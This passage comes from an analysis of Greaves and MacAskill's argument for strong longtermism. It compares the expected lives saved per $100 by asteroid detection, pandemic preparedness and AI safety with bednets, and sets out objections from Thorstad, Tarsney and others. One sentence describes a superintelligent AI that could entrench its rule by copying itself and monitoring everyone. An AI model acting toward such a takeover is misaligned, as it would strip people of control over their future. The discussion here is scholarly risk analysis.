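The omission looks like a mistake. Newberry's figures imply that the follow-up search is ten times as cost-effective as the original one, though it costs twice his $600 million and addresses a hundredth of the risk. It should be 200 times less cost-effective, and 200 × $18,000 is indeed $3.6 million. Greaves and MacAskill apply both factors, so the omission doesn't affect their result. If astronomers search further and again find nothing, the remaining risk will shrink, and so will the value of the next search.

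The same factors probably explain much of the difference from Matheny's $2.50 per life-year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who say they follow Matheny, assume a population of ten billion for 1.6 million years, or 1.6 × 10^16 years of life. If Matheny's 8 billion life-years come from a future of that size, the $20 billion lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 2 million, or 2.5 × 10^-15 per $100. That is about 9,000 times the 2021 figure for the remaining asteroids. A future of that size contains about 1.6 × 10^14 lives of a century each, which is close to the restricted estimate. The draft's asteroid case therefore held for a modest future population because it assumed a far larger reduction in risk.

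### How likely is an extinction-level pandemic?

The 1 in 22,000 risk of extinction from a pandemic is a compromise between estimates that differ enormously. Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried three methods, which they describe as initial guesses:

- **A survey.** Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks gave a median estimate of 2% for extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100, and 0.05% for a natural one.
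- **Laboratory research.** Starting from a risk assessment of work on dangerous pathogens in the United States, they doubled the chance of an accidental pandemic to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplied by four to cover other countries. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would end humanity, a number they call "somewhat arbitrary". The risk per century is between 1.6 × 10^-6 and 8 × 10^-5.
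- **Past attacks and wars.** Deaths from terrorism and war roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event less likely by a constant factor. Extending this pattern to events that kill over five billion people, and assuming that a tenth of those lead to extinction, gives about 1.4 × 10^-4 per century for biological terrorism and 5 × 10^-5 for biological warfare.

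Greaves and MacAskill set the survey aside as flawed and take the geometric mean of the other two methods' estimates (the square root of their product). They don't show their steps, but we can recover their figure by using 1.1 × 10^-5 for laboratory research, which is the geometric mean of its range, and 1.9 × 10^-4 for attacks and wars, which is the sum of the two rates.

Greaves and MacAskill chose this average so that the highest estimate wouldn't dominate. But someone who gives the two methods equal credence should use the ordinary average, for the same reason that the paper uses the expected number of future lives and not the median. The risk is then roughly 1 in 8,700, and on the restricted estimate pandemic preparedness delivers about 0.046 lives per $100, nearly twice as many as bednets. Their choice is therefore cautious by the paper's own standards, and it puts pandemic preparedness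 below bednets on this estimate.

Less cautious inputs change the answer far more. If the survey's 2% is used, the same spending yields 8 lives per $100 on the restricted estimate, 320 times the benchmark. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* quotes a higher estimate from the philosopher Toby Ord, 3% over the next century for engineered pandemics, though his figure includes disasters that permanently reduce humanity's potential without killing everyone. At the other extreme, with the lowest figure for laboratory research, preparedness is about a fortieth as good as bednets.

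The costs are somewhat uncertain too. The World Bank estimated that bringing human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9 to $3.4 billion a year over five years and prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extrapolate from this to a cost of $250 billion for a century of protection. They lower the assumed reduction in extinction risk from 20% to 1% because anyone trying to end humanity would probably design a pathogen to defeat medical defences. Greaves and MacAskill add that the money would go to general healthcare and a programme aimed at the worst pathogens might do better. That is plausible, but they don't estimate how much better.

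On the restricted estimate, saving a life through pandemic preparedness costs about $5,500, compared with the paper's figure of $4,000 for bednets. Preparedness would save more lives per dollar than bednets if the bednet figure rose above $5,500, and ten times as many if it rose to $55,000.

### Where the AI figure comes from

The AI calculation multiplies two percentages, and one has much more evidence behind it than the other. For the 0.1% risk of catastrophe, Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of 352 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2018. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level machine intelligence. Participants at the 2008 Oxford conference also gave a median of 5%, though people who attend a conference on catastrophic risks may be unusually worried about them. Greaves and MacAskill summarise expert opinion as 1%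 to 10%, but use 0.1%, a tenth of the lowest figure in that range.

Such surveys are weak evidence about something that has never happened. In the 2019 draft, Greaves and MacAskill noted that the answers in the Grace survey seemed inconsistent. The median researcher gave even odds that labour would be fully automated within about 100 years, but others in the same survey, asked when AI would outperform humans at all tasks, gave an average of 45 years. Still, a 0.1% risk is far below the experts' 5%, which leaves plenty of room for error. If the 5% is right, AI safety is worth 5,000 lives per $100 on the restricted estimate.

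The claim that $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes has no comparable support. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, and offer the 1% as their own estimate. The two percentages multiply to exactly 0.001% per $1 billion, the figure they asked readers to suppose in the 2019 draft. The 2021 version breaks that figure into parts that we can judge separately, but adds no evidence about what the money achieves.

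AI safety could still match bednets even if the 1% figure is much too high. On the restricted estimate, $1 billion would need to prevent only 1 in 400,000 of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur, or 1 in 40,000 to do ten times as well as bednets. Someone who thinks there's a 99% chance that the money would achieve nothing, and a 1% chance that Greaves and MacAskill are right, should still expect one life per $100, or 40 times the benchmark. The conclusion is therefore hard to reject for anyone who thinks that safety work helps at all, but not for someone who suspects that the work is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it.

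AI safety spending compares surprisingly well with bednets even without counting future people. If an AI catastrophe killed the eight billion people now alive, work to prevent it would save an expected 0.008 of those lives per $100, a third of what bednets achieve. With the experts' 5% risk in place of 0.1%, it would save 0.4, or 16 times as many as bednets. AI safety would then be an excellent near-term project too, and the near-future benchmark would have to rise to reflect that. Even so, on the restricted estimate of 10^14 future lives, the far-future benefit would be over 10,000 times larger than the benefit to people now alive.

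The estimate of what $1 billion could do also assumed that few others were paying for such work. Greaves and MacAskill noted that Open Philanthropy, then the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, spent under $30 million on it in 2020. At that rate, $1 billion would have lasted more than 33 years. As more money goes to the problem, funders use up the best opportunities, and the next $100 does less. A rise in the estimated risk has the opposite effect, so the case could become stronger or weaker as funding and estimated risk change.

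Greaves and MacAskill suggest that readers who find all these estimates too uncertain could instead pay for research into which interventions work, or invest the money until a good opportunity appears. If research showed that even one intervention was far better than bednets, and governments or philanthropists then acted on it, the research could be worth more than anything in the table. They don't calculate the research's value per $100, which would depend on how likely it is to find such an intervention and how much money would then go to that intervention.

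## Objections to multiplying small risk reductions by a vast future

Multiplying a reduction in risk by the number of future lives assumes that the changes we make this century will still matter when most of those people are alive. Few changes last that long. If an action's effects fade quickly enough, most of its expected value comes early, no matter how many people live later. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis, and they accept it for some decisions.

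### Effects that last

Greaves and MacAskill's answer relies on persistent states, which are conditions the world would be expected to stay in for an extremely long time once it entered them. If the world may soon settle into either of two such states, and one is much better than the other, then anything that shifts the odds between them has effects that don't fade over time. Extinction is the clearest example of a persistent state, since humans are very unlikely to evolve a second time. They treat humanity's survival as the other persistent state. Rule by a superintelligent AI could last too, because the AI could copy itself, monitor everyone and never age.

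*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2020) gives several reasons to expect most effects to fade. Experts sometimes predict political and economic events little better than chance, and forecasts get worse at longer range. Tarsney knows of no body of forecasts that extends more than a century ahead. *The scope of longtermism* (Thorstad) adds that very large effects may be too improbable to matter. If an action's possible long-run effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance that it saves more than fifty lives is below one in a million.

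These points carry less weight against work to prevent extinction, because we can know that an extinct species stays extinct without forecasting far-future politics. Survival is a less secure example of a persistent state, because it lasts only if humanity also avoids every later catastrophe. The paper's estimates of future lives mostly assume that it will.

### What Thorstad recalculates

One of the three mistakes Thorstad describes is confusing the risk in a single period with the cumulative risk over all periods. He attributes it to Bostrom, who valued a 10^-8 cut in existential risk by assuming that it secures a billion years of human life. Even a 10^-8 chance of surviving those ten million centuries requires a risk of at most about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20%, roughly 100,000 times higher. Greaves and MacAskill avoid this mistake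 because they multiply a cut in near-term risk by an expected number of lives. But that expected number has to allow for later risks, and neglecting these is the second mistake Thorstad describes.

Thorstad recalculates three of the paper's six scenarios, the ones without digital minds. He keeps the paper's population per century but applies a constant extinction risk of 20%, 1% or 0.1% per century. The estimate for the Earth scenario falls from 10^14 lives to 4 × 10^10 at 20% risk, 10^12 at 1% and 10^13 at 0.1%. The Solar System estimate falls from 10^27 to between 4 × 10^19 and 10^22, and the Milky Way estimate from 10^36 to between 4 × 10^25 and 10^28.

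The Milky Way figures still exceed the main estimate of 10^24, but only because Thorstad generously assumes that the galaxy is full from the start. At a 20% risk per century, humanity has about a one in five billion chance of lasting 10,000 years, and crossing the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light would take about a million years.

Thorstad's cost calculations use Millett and Snyder-Beattie's model of pandemic spending, and he doesn't recalculate the paper's figures for lives per $100. For the two methods that Greaves and MacAskill also use, the original cost was $18 to $1,600 per year of life. If the spending lowers risk only in this century and total extinction risk stays at 20% per century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $3.1 million. If total risk is 1% per century, the cost is $1,800 to $150,000. His benchmark for global health work is about $100.

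For the third mistake, neglecting how populations grow and shrink, Thorstad relies largely on Geruso and Spears's projection of a long decline in births.

Thorstad says Greaves and MacAskill estimate that early asteroid detection cost fourteen cents per life saved, but that figure isn't in their June 2021 paper. Their low estimate is 500 lives per $100, or 20 cents per life, and their main estimate is a minute fraction of a cent per life. Thorstad doesn't show his working. He may have divided the survey's total cost of $71 million by 500 million lives, which gives 14 cents. But on the main estimate, each $100 saves 500 million lives, so this would divide the cost of the whole programme by the benefit of only $100 of spending. Or he may have used the low estimate with a rounder impact risk of 1 in a million, in place of Newberry's 1 in 1.5 million, which also gives 14 cents. The figure only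 illustrates the longtermist position, so his criticisms don't depend on it.

Thorstad's other asteroid estimate, in *The scope of longtermism*, matters more. He calculates that the Spaceguard Survey cost about $7 per life if 10^13 people are still to come, and he grants, partly for the sake of argument, that longtermism was true of Congress's decision to fund it. His inputs are a cost of $70 million, one impact by an asteroid over 1 km every 6,000 centuries, and a one-in-a-million chance that such an impact would end humanity. These give $7 only if we leave out the 1-in-6,000 chance of an impact in a given century. Including it raises the cost to about $42,000 per life, even if advance warning always prevents extinction. That is ten times the cost of saving a life with bednets, so on these inputs he concedes too much.

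### If the risk never falls

If the risk of extinction is r in every century, humanity can expect to last 1/r centuries. With ten billion lives per century, the expected number of future lives is 10^10/r. Thorstad's totals are slightly lower because he counts only the centuries that humanity completes. The table applies this formula to the paper's figures for AI safety and pandemic preparedness.

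| Constant risk per century | Expected future lives | AI safety, lives per $100 | Pandemic preparedness, lives per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 6 × 10^10 | 0.06 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 100 | 10^12 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10^13 | 10 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10^14 | 100 | 0.02 |
| 1 in a million | 10^16 | 10,000 | 2 |

Even the restricted estimate of 10^14 therefore requires a risk of only 1 in 10,000 per century. Greaves and MacAskill put the risk from AI alone at 0.1% this century, which is ten times as high. The two figures are consistent only if the risk later falls.

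If the risk stays at 1 in 6 per century, which is Toby Ord's estimate for this one, AI safety still does 2.4 times as much good as bednets. But its far-future benefit can't be ten times its near-future benefit, whatever it costs. Spending that lowers this century's extinction risk by a small amount d saves an expected d × 8 billion of the people now alive and adds d × 60 billion later lives, which is only 7.5 times as many. The work might be well worth paying for, but mostly on grounds that anyone worried about the next few decades could accept.

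Higher risk can also make prevention less valuable. On this model, removing 1% of this century's risk lowers the probability of extinction by 0.01 × r. Multiplying that by 10^10/r gives 100 million lives, whatever r is. Removing all of it is worth ten billion lives, or one century's population. A cut of fixed size, such as one percentage point, is worth less the more dangerous later centuries are. Thorstad calls this a dialectical flip, because people who stress how much danger humanity is in may be weakening their own case. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, describes a parallel effect on incentives. In its model, higher extinction risk makes people who care about their descendants more impatient, and so less willing to invest in reducing that risk.

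### Could the risk fall?

Defenders of longtermism usually reply that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad calls this the Time of Perils hypothesis. It can dominate the calculation even if we think it unlikely. If we give 1% credence to a future with a risk of one in a million per century, that future contributes 0.01 × 10^16 = 10^14 expected lives, which is enough on its own to restore the restricted estimate.

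The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes this reply with larger numbers in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025). He argues that Thorstad's corrections remove a few orders of magnitude, while even a 0.01% chance of a future with 10^52 people leaves 10^48 in expectation. This is the asymmetry argument again, so it depends entirely on the small credence, and Thorstad has insisted that anyone who gives real weight to so strong a claim must argue for it extensively.

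In *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Mathers (2025) asked other effective altruists for an answer to Thorstad and suggested one himself. Most dangers other than AI threaten a single planet, so with about sixty independent colonies the risk might fall below 1 in 100,000 per century. Humanity might also face the danger from AI only once, when it first builds superintelligent systems. If we survive that, a well-disposed AI might protect us from other threats.

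Against this, Thorstad points out that every later generation would have to keep the risk low, mostly for the benefit of people it will never meet. He calculates that if we run a one-in-ten risk now, 100,000 generations would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million. That comparison makes the problem look worse than it is, because a 10% risk lowers the expected future by only a tenth, and if we survive it, nobody has to make up for it later.

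How soon the risk falls matters more. If it stays at 1 in 6 per century for ten centuries, we have a 16% chance of reaching the safe period. If it stays there for a hundred, the chance is about one in 80 million, and the safe period adds almost nothing to the expected number of lives. So the 1% credence has to be in the risk falling fairly soon and staying low for millions of years. Given the case for colonies, 1% seems defensible, but so does 0.01%. At 0.01%, the expected number would be 10^12 lives, which would make AI safety 40 times as good as bednets and pandemic preparedness less than a hundredth as good.

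### Tarsney's model

Tarsney also uses a constant rate of decay, but lets civilisation grow. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is certain to yield 10,000 quality-adjusted life-years (years of life weighted by health). The other slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. He assumes that people then settle space in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. Earth yields six billion life-years annually, and each settled star yields 5% of that. Every year, there is a fixed chance r of an event, such as a later extinction, that cancels whatever the spending achieved.

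The second option has the higher expected value if r is below 0.000135 per year, or about 1.3% per century. This threshold implies that the $1 million raises the chance of survival by about 2 × 10^-14. Greaves and MacAskill's AI figure implies an increase of 10^-8 for the same money, half a million times as much, so Tarsney's assumption is very cautious.

The result depends far more on space settlement than on anything on Earth. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, so their expected value is proportional to 1/r^4, where r is the risk per century, at least while settlement stays within the galaxy. With the same inputs but no settlement, the risk would have to be about one in a million per century. In Thorstad's version of the model with slower expansion, settlers take a thousand years to develop each planet before moving on to a star five light-years away, and the threshold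 falls from 1.3% to about 0.15% per century.

Nobody knows r, so it is natural to average over its possible values, but the lowest values then account for most of the expected value. Settlement is worth about 10,000 times as much if r is 0.1% per century as if it is 1%. Someone who gave the lower figure a credence of one in a thousand would still get ten times as much expected value from it as from the higher one. Tarsney therefore concludes that longtermism looks robust if we simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world its advantage depends entirely on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

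### Two small probabilities

Many people think it is reckless to act on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of choosing between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die. A decision theory that always requires such gambles, given a large enough prize, is called fanatical. Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

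Greaves and MacAskill reply that the probabilities may not be so small. We wear helmets and seat belts to reduce risks of about one in a million, the chance of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride or a 500-mile drive. They say society's chance of affecting the far future is well above that. In their example, $1 billion spent on AI safety has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe.

None of their other examples passes this test. Spending $250 billion on pandemic preparedness has a 1 in 2.2 million chance of preventing extinction. The original asteroid survey had a chance of about 1 in 3 billion. *Paper summary*, a digest of the argument, puts the chance at 1 in 300 billion for the search for the remaining asteroids.

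The seat-belt comparison also covers only the chance that the spending prevents a catastrophe, and leaves out the chance that a vast future then follows. Someone who reaches the main estimate of 10^24 lives through a one-in-a-thousand credence in a fully settled Solar System has to multiply the two chances. For the $1 billion on AI, the chance of both preventing a catastrophe and securing that future is one in 100 million. On the low estimate, which can come from a one-in-a-billion credence, it is one in 100 trillion. The seat-belt test is easiest to pass with a future of about 10^14 lives, if we think a future of that size is reasonably likely.

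Greaves and MacAskill calculate that an individual donor's gift of $10,000 lowers the risk by even less, one in ten billion. They say this follows if a reduction of 1 in 100,000 costs $10 billion, but it follows only if the cost is $1 billion, the figure in their AI calculation. They accept that we rarely act on such odds in ordinary life, and suggest that our intuitions about them are unreliable.

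Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argued in 2020 that refusing to be fanatical has serious costs. Swapping a certain benefit for a gamble that is 1% less likely to pay off but has a vastly larger prize seems a good trade. After about 2,750 such trades, the chance of winning is one in a trillion. If every trade was an improvement, and "better than" is transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C), the last gamble is better than the certain benefit. To avoid this conclusion, we have to refuse some trade, however large the new prize and however slight the drop in probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, and show that it leads to extreme risk aversion and can make our choices depend on how things are going in distant places that we can't affect.

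This makes it hard to ignore small probabilities on principle. But it doesn't help us estimate them, and in Tarsney's model a lot can depend on the estimates.

### Arbitrary credences

Because so little evidence constrains the inputs, a critic can say that strong longtermism only reflects its defenders' own guesses. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people accept enormous figures partly out of deference to authority, and make too little use of data and detailed models that might correct them. Thorstad similarly concludes from his own criticisms that if the standard calculations left out three important factors, they have probably left out others.

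Greaves and MacAskill consider a version of this worry about missing factors. They say that longtermists in the Middle Ages might have tried to spread Christianity by force, because they couldn't have foreseen what science would do. We may be just as unaware of what matters most. They reply that we can include a catch-all for possibilities we haven't thought of, and that it is still rational to act on our best assessment. That may be right about what is rational, but the medieval example gives us good reason to distrust any particular estimate.

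Some philosophers think that when evidence is this poor, we should use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If spending on AI safety does less expected good than spending on bednets under some probabilities in a reasonable range, strong longtermism isn't definitely true. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable range extends that far, though they are less sure of this than of their view about single estimates.

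They sympathise with the charge of arbitrariness, but think that only unreasonable inputs would defeat their argument. In their example, someone expects 10^14 future lives, puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.001%, and thinks $1 billion would remove 0.001% of that risk. Each $100 would then save

10^14 × 0.00001 × 0.00001 / 10^7 = 0.001 lives,

or a twenty-fifth of what bednets achieve. (The 10^7 is the number of $100 lots in $1 billion.) Greaves and MacAskill call this combination unreasonable, while admitting that the issue is contentious. The risk figure does look too low beside the 1% to 10% that experts gave. It isn't beyond challenge, though. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that many longtermists treat AI as the leading existential risk of the century, so doubts about the arguments for that risk also weaken the wider case for longtermism.

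Less extreme assumptions are enough to make AI safety spending no more effective than bednets. If total extinction risk stays at 1% per century, the expected number of future lives is 10^12. If the risk from AI is 0.1%, as in the paper, but $1 billion prevents 0.025% of AI catastrophes instead of 1%, AI safety saves 0.025 lives per $100, the same as bednets. No hard evidence favours 1% over 0.025%. However, anyone who holds this view must be almost certain that the total risk will never fall, because a 1% credence in a future with a risk of one in a million per century would make the same spending about 100 times as effective as bednets.
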